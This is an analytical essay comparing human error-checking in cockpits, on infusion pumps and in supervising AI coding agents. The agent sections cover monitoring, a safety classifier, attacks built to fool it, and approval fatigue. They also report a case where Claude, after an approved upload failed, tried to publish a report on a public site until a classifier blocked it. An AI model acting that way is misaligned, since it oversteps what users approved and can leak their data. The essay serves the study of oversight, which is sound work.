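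Dismukes and Berman recorded 43 occasions on which a pilot answered a checklist item without looking, answered before looking, or gave the wrong answer. One captain answered "On" when an air supply was off. Dismukes and Berman offer several explanations, which they call somewhat speculative. A pilot who set the switch a minute earlier may answer from memory, and may confuse that memory with one from the previous flight. A pilot may also look at the switch so briefly that they see the position they expect, or may have given the same answer so many times that they say it automatically.

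This can happen even to diligent crews, because people naturally perform a practised routine faster and with less thought, and reading each item as if for the first time feels slow and clumsy. The checks also tend to come when the crew is busy. According to an airline industry study cited in the Flight Safety Foundation guide, route changes at critical moments were the leading contributor to wrong entries in the flight management system, followed by distraction.

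Crews can also merge two checks into one. Many checklists are meant for confirming the most important switches after the pilot has set the switches from memory in a fixed order. On 48 occasions, pilots skipped that first step and set the switches as they read the checklist. This saves time, but items that are not on the list may get no attention, and the others are checked once instead of twice.

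Dismukes and Berman doubt that telling pilots to follow procedures more carefully will achieve much, and recommend changing what pilots have to say and do. A pilot who must answer with the actual value has to find it, whereas "set" fits any value. Items that cover several switches should require a separate answer for each. On one airline's checklist, the answer "Checked" to the single item "Pressurization" was meant to cover four switches and two indicators. Splitting such items makes a checklist longer, though, which gives pilots more chances to skip something.

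RASG-PA similarly suggests questions that a pilot can't answer by habit alone: which mode did I engage, which target did I set, and what have I prepared the aircraft to do next? When a second pilot checks the altitude, it should help to recall the number from the clearance before looking at the window. Hospitals use the same principle in independent double checks, where a second person works out the correct value without seeing the first person's answer.

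Dismukes and Berman say that a glance of less than 0.3 seconds is too short for pilots to take in the information properly, and they suggest using eye trackers in training to show pilots how briefly they look. Electronic checklists can help by sensing the position of some switches and showing which items remain, but pilots may become less thorough in setting the switches before they run the checklist.

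Training can also expose pilots to errors that are rare in normal flights. Dismukes and Berman suggest that during an ungraded simulator session, an instructor privately ask one pilot to make a deliberate mistake for the other to catch. If the first pilot sets 10,000 feet after a clearance to 11,000 and the other confirms it, both will learn that the check had become rote.

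## Checking the programming of an infusion pump

An infusion pump pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. A nurse selects the drug, enters the dose and rate, and presses start. If a setting is wrong, the pump still works as instructed, so watching for malfunctions won't reveal the mistake. The first outward sign may be harm to the patient, whereas a wrong altitude eventually shows in an aircraft's flight path, where a controller may spot it. The pump allows a clear test of checking at the instruction stage because researchers can plant a wrong number and see whether anyone finds it before the drug starts to flow.

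### A missing division and a misplaced decimal point

A doctor ordered 5,250 mg of the chemotherapy drug fluorouracil for a cancer patient, to run over four days. The bag contained 45.57 mg per millilitre, so the correct rate was

5,250 ÷ 45.57 ÷ 96 hours ≈ 1.2 mL per hour.

The nurse used a calculator but programmed 28.8 mL per hour, the amount the pump should have delivered in a day. The nurse had probably forgotten to divide by 24. The patient came back four hours later with an empty bag. Nobody could reverse the overdose, and she died. ISMP Canada's *Fluorouracil Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2007) examines her death. When human factors investigators recreated the task with five nurses from the same hospital and the same pump, three of them entered incorrect data.

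Misplacing a decimal point is a simpler way to get the rate wrong. Kuitunen, Kärkkäinen and colleagues (2022), in *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*, examined 601 medication error reports from a neonatal intensive care unit in Helsinki, of which 21 involved a wrong infusion rate. In one case, the prescribed rate for norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, was 0.03 mL per hour, but somebody programmed 0.3. At the unit's standard concentration of 40 micrograms per millilitre, the baby would have received

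0.3 × 40 = 12 micrograms per hour instead of 0.03 × 40 = 1.2.

The display would show 0.3 mL per hour. If it also showed the volume delivered, that would be 0.6 mL after two hours. The two readings would agree because both depend on the same wrong entry, much as the Royal Majesty's chart and map agreed because they used the same receiver. The syringe would contain only about half a millilitre less than it should. A nurse who didn't compare the displayed rate with the order could look at the pump every ten minutes all night and see nothing wrong.

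The pump itself can also cause the error. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* describes earlier models on which one press of a key could register twice. A nurse who thought she had entered 36 mL per hour had programmed 366.

### What a checklist item adds

White and colleagues (2010) tested whether a better checklist would help a second nurse find such errors. Ten nurses from an outpatient chemotherapy unit worked in a laboratory set up like their own clinic, where actors playing patients interrupted them. Another actor played the nurse who had programmed the pumps. Each participant checked 14 pumps, seven with the unit's existing checklist and seven with a new one. Half the nurses used the old checklist first.

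| Planted error | Found with the old checklist | Found with the new checklist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pump programmed incorrectly | 54 of 60 (90%) | 48 of 60 (80%) |
| Wrong patient | 3 of 20 (15%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Drug label did not match the order | 9 of 20 (45%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Order clinically wrong for the patient | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Only the difference for wrong-patient errors was statistically significant. The old form included the armband check only in the instructions at the top. The new form made it a separate item, with instructions to compare the name and record number on the armband with those on the drug label, so nurses reached the check as they worked and knew exactly what to look at. By contrast, both forms included a check of the label against the order without specifying which details to compare, and nurses missed about half of the mismatches.

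The new checklist also included a reminder to stop and ask whether the order made sense, but nurses still found none of the clinical errors. This is limited evidence against general reminders, because a more specific item might have failed too. The clinical errors were the hardest to find, since nurses had to compare the order with what they knew about chemotherapy. For the other errors, they could compare two names or numbers in front of them.

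A specific checklist item can at least direct the nurse to a likely mistake. *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, describes a hospital where several people might recalculate a patient's body surface area while nobody checks that the chemotherapy is for the correct cycle and day. Another general instruction to check the order carefully would probably not fix that.

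### When two checks are worth one

Suppose that two nurses each miss 30% of errors. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss an error is

0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, or 9%.

If the second nurse misses everything the first one missed, the result is

0.3 × 1 = 0.3, or 30%,

and the second check has caught nothing extra. Many pairs probably fall somewhere in between. If the second nurse simply accepts the first one's answer half the time and otherwise checks independently, the pair will miss

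0.3 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.195, or about 20%.

A checker who has seen the first person's answer finds it easier to accept. ISMP gives the example of a nurse who holds up a syringe and a vial, says that this is five units of insulin and asks a colleague to check it. The colleague then expects to see five. If the nurse had asked how much was in the syringe, the colleague would have had to read the scale. Redoing the calculation from the order should help even more. Someone following another person's calculation for the fluorouracil pump might overlook the missing division, but someone starting from the order would get 28.8 only by leaving out the same step.

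In a 2016 study that ISMP cites, only a quarter of clinicians considered independence essential to a double check, and three-quarters preferred to do the check together.

Working separately also doesn't guarantee that two people will make different mistakes. ISMP distinguishes errors that arise in one person's mind, such as a miscalculation, from those that a confusing label or badly designed device encourages. A second person is much less likely to catch the second kind, because the same label or device can mislead them too. If three out of five nurses enter wrong data into a pump, changing the pump is better than asking a sixth nurse to program it separately.

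White and colleagues also tried to make the second check more independent. The old form began with details found on the order and drug label but not on the pump, so nurses tended to look there first and already knew what the pump should show. The new form began with six items in the same sequence as the pump's prompts. Nurses were no better at detecting programming errors with the new form. The researchers suspected that nurses now saw what they expected when they compared the completed checklist with the order, which would mean the bias had only moved to a later step.

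### One nurse or two

Douglass and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to single or double checking in a simulated case of adult sepsis. The researchers planted two errors, a wrong vial and a wrong dose for the patient's weight. Single checks caught the wrong vial 54% of the time, while double checks always caught it. Catching the wrong dose required a calculation, and single checks caught it 9% of the time (2 of 22 pairs), compared with 33% for double checks (7 of 21). With so few pairs, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time.

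The second nurse sometimes made things worse by rushing the first nurse or reassuring them when they were right to be concerned. PSNet's *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (2018), a summary on a US government patient safety site, also notes that double checking helped, but many errors still went undetected.

A randomised simulation trial published in March 2026 provides a closer test of independent double checks. In 41 two-hour sessions, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals gave medicines both with single checks and with independent double checks. The sessions included 640 opportunities to detect an error. Nurses caught 66.3% of errors with single checks and 77.7% with double checks, which took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

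A single check therefore missed 33.7% of errors. Two equally good, independent checks would together have missed about 11% (0.337 × 0.337). The pairs missed 22.3%, about halfway between the rate for independent checks and the rate for a single check, even though the nurses were supposed to check separately.

Part of the shortfall may have come from nurses trying less hard when they knew someone else would check. Nurses with less than five years' experience detected 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first checker in a pair. Hearing another nurse's answer can't explain this difference, because the first checker has not yet been given one.

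For these early-career nurses, double checks caught 67% of errors and single checks 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. For experienced nurses, double checks raised detection from 63.2% to 82.5%. But experienced nurses caught a smaller share of errors with single checks than early-career nurses did, so they had more room to improve. This one trial is not enough to conclude that only experienced nurses benefit from a second check.

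### Double checks on the ward

Nurses rarely do independent double checks, even when hospital policy requires them. Westbrook and colleagues had observers shadow 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. A reviewer then compared each dose with the child's records without knowing how the nurses had checked it.

The policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did one for 36 of them (1%). For 92.5%, they did what the researchers called a primed check, in which one nurse gave the other information that could influence the result, such as the name of the drug. The remaining 6.5% had an incomplete double check or none.

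Where the policy required double checking, the error rate was about 72 per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without. These rates are so high partly because the researchers counted any departure from the order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except errors in timing. After adjusting for other factors, they found no significant benefit from double checking, but their results didn't rule out a reduction of up to about a third in the odds of an error. Only 36 checks were independent, too few to show whether checking independently would have worked better.

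Each double check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes. At about 1,800 doses a day across the hospital, that came to about 133 hours of nursing time every day.

When double checking was optional, nurses double-checked about a quarter of doses, and those doses had fewer errors (29 per 100, compared with 37 for the others). Less experienced nurses were more likely to ask for a check. Perhaps the check is more useful when a nurse asks for it because they are unsure, since they have a particular question in mind. But the nurses chose which doses to double-check, so other differences between the doses could explain the result.

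Other observations show that nurses and doctors can perform a check without catching the error. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors in ordering or preparing drugs were still correctable when nurses reached the double check, but the check caught none of them. In 14 cases the nurses had checked the step that was wrong. *Opioid Room of Horrors*, another simulation, found that participants completed a median of only one of seven double-check items. They checked the dosage most often, but only 48% of the time.

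The systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* identified 13 studies of widely varying quality. PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* responds that the two good-quality studies that tested effectiveness, the trial by Douglass and colleagues and an observational study, both found fewer errors or better error detection with double checks. The five weaker studies had mixed results.

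A newer review, *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the main barriers. It also warns that a check recorded as complete may not have been independent. So a hospital that counts signatures could report near-perfect compliance even if almost all its second checks were primed.

ISMP recommends reserving independent double checks for a few high-risk tasks. It considers barcode scanning more reliable for confirming the patient, drug and dose, but suggests that a second person may be the best safeguard against pump programming errors. ISMP says independent double checks can detect up to 95% of errors, but two of the studies it cites for that figure were of pharmacy work. The 78% in the 2026 trial is probably a better guide to what nurses can achieve when giving medicines.

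### Limits built into the pump

Many hospitals now use "smart pumps", which compare the programmed rate with preset limits for each drug. As *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)* explains, a nurse can override a soft limit after confirming the entry but cannot override a hard limit.

Kuitunen and colleagues tested soft limits before the Helsinki unit introduced them. They set each limit 10% above the highest usual dose, then programmed pumps for two imaginary babies weighing 1 kg and 3.5 kg. None of the 32 usual doses caused an alert. The table shows the results when the researchers entered wrong rates.

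| Simulated mistake | Cases that caused an alert |
| --- | --- |
| Ten times the intended rate | 32 of 32 (100%) |
| Five times the intended rate | 26 of 32 (81%) |
| Twice the intended rate | 12 of 32 (38%) |
| The rate for a different drug | 24 of 98 (24%) |

The limits missed errors because they were based on the highest usual dose of each drug, not on what the doctor had ordered for that baby. If the intended dose is low, a nurse can enter several times as much without exceeding the limit. Even the perfect result for tenfold errors depends on the starting doses the researchers tested. For a 1 kg baby, the norepinephrine limit was 0.82 mL per hour. The unit's own error report describes a rate of 0.3 instead of the prescribed 0.03, which would have caused no alert in that baby at the standard concentration. The researchers tested no prescribed rate as low as 0.03.

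Dose limits also don't reveal that a nurse has connected the wrong drug. In the simulation reported in *The impact of traditional and smart pump infusion technology* (Trbovich, Pinkney and colleagues, 2010), nurses corrected 60% of wrong-drug errors whether they used traditional pumps, smart pumps or smart pumps with barcode scanners. In a hospital survey cited in the ECLIPSE paper, Husch and colleagues found 37 infusions with rate errors and 14 with the wrong medication. They estimated that smart pumps without links to other hospital systems would have prevented only one of these errors.

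The software can't help when staff bypass it by programming the pump in its basic mode. PSNet's *Optimizing the use of dose error reduction software on intravenous infusion pumps* (2024) describes a children's hospital where compliance with the software was initially only 46%. Updating the list of drugs and limits increased the software's use and reduced alerts more than any other change.

When alerts do appear, staff usually override them. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions. The pumps produced about one alert for every three infusions that used the software. Staff overrode 92.9% of soft-limit alerts and 96.4% of all alerts they could override, including warnings about large changes in rate. The researchers work for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps, and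 their data come from one type of pump from 2014 to 2020.

Some of those overrides may have been appropriate, because an alert can appear when a doctor has deliberately ordered an unusually high dose. The data don't show which ones were, so we can't tell from them how often staff ignored a dangerous error. But every unnecessary alert gives a nurse another reason to expect the next one to be unnecessary.

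Hard limits avoid this problem because staff can't override them. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* covers more than 370,000 infusion starts in newborns and infants. Hard limits blocked 160 attempts to give too much, some many times the maximum dose. Staff overrode 79% of soft-limit alerts, but they reprogrammed or cancelled 2,093 infusions after seeing one. Hospitals can't make every limit hard, though, because intensive care patients sometimes need more than the usual maximum. Kuitunen and colleagues used only soft limits for this reason.

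Another approach is to send the order electronically to the pump, so that the nurse only has to verify the settings and start the infusion. VanHorn (2024), in *Smart Pump Interoperability in a Pediatric Hospital*, argues that less manual programming could prevent errors that fall within the dose limits. The connection should prevent a nurse from typing 0.3 when the order is for 0.03. But three of the six decimal errors that Kuitunen and colleagues identified occurred in the order. The connection would transfer those errors to the pump, and a nurse comparing the pump with the order would find that the two matched.

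## Supervising AI coding agents

A programmer who uses a coding agent may write only a few sentences and leave most of the decisions to the agent, which reads the existing code, edits files, runs commands and reports when it has finished. By contrast, a nurse who programs a pump enters every number, so a colleague can compare each one with the order.

The programmer can catch a mistake when stating the task, when approving a plan (if the agent presents one), when approving individual actions, and when reviewing the result. Suppose a gym wants a program that adds up what each member owes. The request may omit refunds, and the plan may then omit them too. A permission prompt may show that the agent is about to delete the membership database. But if the request and the plan both mention refunds and the code doesn't handle them, only someone who reads or tests the code can discover the mistake.

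### Code that passes its checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how well people review an agent's finished work. They began by interviewing 12 regular users of generative AI. One used to examine the AI's work but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job, and another scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked. Some didn't notice they had stopped checking until something went visibly wrong. One of them "snapped" out of it after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

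The researchers then gave 36 people, most of them intermediate Python programmers, six short programming tasks in two rounds of three. In each round the agent produced correct code for one task, visibly wrong code for another and silently wrong code for the third. Participants had to run a set of hidden checks before handing in their work. The silently wrong code passed these checks, while the visibly wrong code failed them and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions. They could also read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, reopen the requirements and question the agent.

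Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the other 43 (79%), they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were barely more confident in the code they had fixed, so their ratings would not have identified the bad code.

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Mean confidence | Mean time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Billing | Ignored refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 | 4.5 | 6.1 min |
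| Tags | Sorted class tags as if "HIIT" and "hiit" were different | 6 of 12 | 3.8 | 10.1 min |
| Waiting list | Kept a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.3 | 6.4 min |
| Equipment | Kept a machine's first listed reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.0 | 7.9 min |
| Attendance | Dropped members from every class after their first | 3 of 12 | 4.1 | 7.3 min |
| Timetable | Merged classes that were back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.1 | 8.7 min |

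More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Self-described beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Similarly, in Kessel and Wickens's tracking experiment, practice at doing the task helped people monitor it later.

### Checking the wrong thing

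In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants went beyond the compulsory checks, but often only by rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own code.

In 40 tasks they examined something that this particular program might plausibly get wrong. In 35 of those they produced evidence of the defect, in 30 they understood it, and in 26 they fixed the code. (They fixed the other two defects without a targeted check.) As in the first section, the chances multiply:

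40/71 × 35/40 × 30/35 × 26/30 = 26/71, or about 0.37.

More defects were missed at the first step, choosing a relevant check, than at any later step. Even if everyone who chose a relevant check had then done everything right, they would have fixed only 56% of the defects this way.

The billing task shows why. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would give a correct total. Participants could expose the defect only by entering a charge and an equal refund and checking whether the total was zero. In five tasks across the study, participants had output in front of them that revealed the defect but didn't recognise what it meant, much like the pilots who looked at the "VNAV ALT" label and did nothing.

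Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks in which they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. Some of the extra minutes must be a result of finding the defect, since correcting it and testing the correction takes time, so the difference alone doesn't show that people should slow down. Time also didn't help much when people looked in the wrong place. They spent longer on the timetable than on the billing, but only one of 12 fixed the timetable.

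The pauses may be more informative than the total. Participants spent about 62% of the time not typing when they fixed the defect, and about 43% when they didn't. They may have been reading and thinking during the pauses, but they may also have been waiting for the agent to reply. Neither eye movements nor heart measurements reliably distinguished successful reviews from failed ones.

### After a visible failure

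Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure made people more careful and that a single success was enough to undo that effect.

That may be true, but the result is weaker than it looks. The 11 tasks came from only six people. If their extra care had worn off, they should have returned to the usual rate of about 40%, not fallen to 9%. Participants also did no better overall on silent defects that came after a visible failure than on those that came before one in the same round. (The paper gives 40% and 39%, but its counts for the different task orders imply 37% and 42%.) And by the second round, everybody had seen a visible failure. The paper calls the finding suggestive.

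The evidence that feedback helped is better. Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round. They then saw how their three solutions had done, and in the next round they fixed 18 of 35. More of their checks were relevant and they understood the results better, though they didn't check more often. Practice may explain part of the improvement, and so may suspicion, since one participant concluded from the feedback that the tasks might contain a trap.

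Outside a laboratory, nobody tells programmers that code which passed its tests was wrong until a customer complains. Defects may also be rarer than in this experiment, where the agent's first version was wrong in two of every three tasks, and people miss more signals when signals are rare. On the other hand, nothing depended on the code in the experiment, and one participant said they would have checked more if something had. The 39% also depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted, because six defects like the one in the billing task would have made the same people look twice as good.

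### Approving one command after another

Reviewing the result is too late if the agent has already deleted something, so coding agents can ask for permission before they act. Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's coding agent, did this by default until August 2026.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate doesn't by itself show that they approve too much, because if one command in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9%. To find out whether people are reading the prompts, someone has to plant a command they should refuse.

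Anthropic tested whether people supervising an AI coding agent would refuse a clearly dangerous command. The 1,053 paid testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

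The same commands also went to an automated classifier, a program that judges whether an action is safe, and it blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, or about 5%. If they had been as likely to catch these commands as the ones the classifier blocked, they would have caught about 16. Together, the classifier and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, so adding the testers would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

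Anthropic has an interest in this result, since fewer prompts make its product more pleasant to use. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, and Anthropic doesn't report the classifier's false alarm rate for the comparison. But these limitations don't easily explain the 86% miss rate among professional testers, or the fall during the session.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls it "approval fatigue" when people who must approve one prompt after another stop paying close attention. Reading the prompts carefully also takes a lot of time. Someone who gets 200 a day and spends 20 seconds on each will spend over an hour reading commands that are nearly all harmless.

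Many users avoid permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval. Most of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is almost the same as allowing everything, because a Python program can also delete files. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

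### Letting it run and stepping in

Users can also let the agent work and interrupt it if something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people move towards this as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn is the period from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

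Anthropic reads this as a change of strategy and a sign that experienced users are still monitoring. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* instead emphasizes that these users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the figures, since 9% is nearly double 5% but still leaves 91% of turns uninterrupted.

The interruption rate says little about how many errors people catch, because nobody counted the errors that they let pass. People also interrupt for other reasons. In about a third of cases they were supplying missing technical information or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. (Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these categories.)

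Stepping in also gets harder as the agent works for longer. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Some people also supervise several agents at once. In Anthropic's promotional article *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer describes running three or four sessions in parallel and checking in when he needs to. He goes back to reviewing each action when the work affects other teams, which seems sensible.

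Sometimes the people responsible find out too late to intervene. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, learned only in August 2026 that a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, had been accessed in June. A supervisor might have intervened in June, but by August the company could only investigate and respond.

### Questions, requirements and permissions

Some errors are easier to prevent before the agent starts. If a request is ambiguous, the agent can ask what the user means. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and that on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request.

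When an agent asks about something it is unsure of, the user doesn't have to notice the problem first. But an agent that has confidently misunderstood the request has no reason to ask. Anthropic also cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

Written requirements give the user something to compare the result with, as the controller's clearance does for pilots. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* could reopen the requirements at any time, but they missed most of the silent defects. A requirement was more useful when somebody turned it into a test. One participant noticed that the supplied example didn't test whether the program ignored capital letters. They tested this themselves, and the code failed.

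The best time to write such a test is probably before the agent has produced any code. A user who writes down that a charge and an equal refund must add up to zero is doing something like the first half of an independent double check. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. Some participants asked the agent to write the tests, which is easier, but if the agent has misunderstood how refunds work, its tests may contain the same misunderstanding.

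Users can also limit what the agent may do. Like the hard dose limits on infusion pumps, these limits don't depend on anyone paying attention at the moment of danger. Anthropic's classifier is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending code or passwords to an outside destination. Anyone who wants such an action must leave that mode or run the command themselves. These limits can stop a leak, but they can't prevent errors in the gym's bills.

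### Plans that look right

An agent can also write a plan and wait for the user to approve or edit it. This resembles the cockpit procedure of confirming an entry before activating it, except that the agent writes the entry and the user has to work out whether it is correct.

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested the idea with 248 people and six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights, paying a credit card bill and setting alarms. The agent's original plan was correct for three tasks and flawed for the other three. Some participants could edit the plan, while others had to accept it. Some could also approve or change each action as the agent carried out the plan, while for the rest it ran automatically.

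Everyone said whether they trusted the plan to produce the right outcome. Among the 127 people who couldn't edit it, an average of about 13% distrusted the flawed plans, and about 13% distrusted the correct ones. Their d′, a measure of how well they distinguished flawed plans from correct ones, was therefore about zero, meaning they could have done equally well without reading the plans.

Their trust was less foolish than it sounds, because a flawed plan didn't always lead to failure. The agent got the credit card task right about three-quarters of the time despite its imperfect plan. In the currency task, however, the user wanted two exchanges, and the plan put both into a single step when the agent could take only one action per step. Nobody who had to use that plan got both exchanges done, although at least 80% of them had trusted it.

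Editing helped a little with the currency task, raising the success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%. It lowered the quality of the three plans that were already correct, from the top score of 5 to averages between 4.3 and 4.8. In the alarm task, the success rate fell from around 92% to around 78%. Across all six tasks, letting people edit the plan did not significantly change how often the agent succeeded, and people found the work more demanding.

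A good plan didn't guarantee a good result either. One task was to arrange a trip to Japan with a list of sights and a limit on hotel prices. The plan was correct, but when the agent chose among the suggested itineraries, it often picked one that didn't match the request. It succeeded about 5% of the time when it ran automatically and about 23% when people could correct its actions. Approving the plan couldn't prevent this error, because the agent chose the itinerary afterwards.

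The experiment used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than the models in current coding agents, so its success rates are a poor guide to what agents can do now. The results about people may stay relevant for longer. Better models will write fewer bad plans, but the bad ones may look just as convincing, and people will have fewer chances to learn to recognize them.

Newer agents can also depart from a plan that the user has approved. Anthropic describes a case at the company in which Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive and, when that failed, tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the second attempt and asked the user what to do. Someone who had approved a plan to "upload the report" would have had no reason to object to its wording.

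Mitchell and colleagues cite research by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. The Japanese trip and the failed upload both show the danger of relying on a plan in this way.

Even so, people seem to think harder about plans than about single commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of permission requests. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, since a user can turn down a sound plan because they prefer another approach. But plans at least concern something the user cares about, and they come up much less often than permission requests.

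### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi think the problem gets worse with time, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". To supervise an agent well, people need to know the work, understand what the agent is doing and judge it critically. Handing the work to the agent gives them less practice at all three. This applies Bainbridge's argument about fading skill to judgement as well as manual skill.

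AI coding agents add a mechanism that Bainbridge's process plants didn't have. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident, easily skimmed plans over ones that invite scrutiny. The next supervisors would then find errors harder to spot and approve still more, which would make their approval even worse as training data. This can happen without any developer intending it, as long as approval is an unreliable sign of correctness.

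The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a possibility and don't measure it. Their evidence for lost skill comes largely from other work, such as initial findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people who often used AI agents were no worse at fixing silent defects than people who rarely did, which is slight evidence against lost skill. But the study had only 36 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect, and it didn't follow anyone over time. The short-term failures of attention are much better established than the long-term decline in skill.

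One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The researchers agree that these would help, but point out that explanations can be wrong and that people rarely read them closely. A third objection is that well-trained agents will stop needing supervision. The researchers reply that nobody has shown this yet, and that training based on people's ratings inherits the raters' mistakes.

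Lawmakers have so far chosen to keep people involved. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, and override or disregard it. Gaube and colleagues would judge such oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. A person who approves 97% of prompts and catches one dangerous command in seven is involved, but meets that standard only weakly.

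### Planting errors on purpose

Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing supervisors with "canaries", known errors planted in the agent's output. If a supervisor misses one, the employer can respond with a break, a different task or more training. Planted errors also provide feedback, as simulated threats do in baggage screening. The improvement between rounds in *Looks Fine to Me* suggests that this feedback could be their main benefit.

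A single miss proves little. Suppose that nine supervisors in ten catch 80% of errors and the tenth catches only 40%. If somebody misses one planted error, the chance that they are the weak supervisor rises from 10% to

(0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.25.

The employer would be retraining the wrong person three times out of four. Reliable scores require many planted errors, and each error takes up the supervisor's time and must be removed from the code before anyone uses it.

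The choice of errors matters even more. An employer who planted only mistakes like the ignored refund would think the supervisors were fairly good, while one who planted only merged timetables would think they were very poor. If the errors all resemble each other, people will also learn to look for those and may neglect others. Mitchell and colleagues similarly warn that a measure loses its value once people work to improve their score. They also warn that testing is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge people's performance.

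### Letting software do the watching

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans have run in "auto mode", in which a classifier reviews each action in place of the user. It lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. When it blocks an action, Claude usually tries another approach. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again. In October, Anthropic announced that it would make auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps too.

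Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with the testers, because users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes and an AI model graded the harm.

The classifier also misses some attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it in response to some of them. Anthropic points out that these attacks were designed to fool the classifier, so the figure isn't its miss rate in ordinary use.

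The case for automating command approval is strong. Fatigue doesn't affect the classifier after 50 prompts, and the testers caught almost nothing that it missed. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks, to save human attention for decisions that need judgement.

But the classifier looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. Writing code that ignores a refund or merges two classes is none of these. A program that checks the agent's work can catch the merged classes only if someone has told it that back-to-back classes should stay separate. Automating the permission prompts therefore leaves the programmer to review the result, and the programmer will have seen less of how the agent produced it.

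Someone else could share that work. Gaube and colleagues distinguish overseeing single outputs as they appear from overseeing the whole system, where people look for patterns across many tasks and change the system or how it is used. A reviewer who finds the refund error in one program could search the agent's other work for the same mistake and add a test for it. This review would come too late for the first customer, but it wouldn't depend on every programmer thinking to check refunds.

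Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves, rather than use auto mode, when the agent is making high-stakes changes to live systems.
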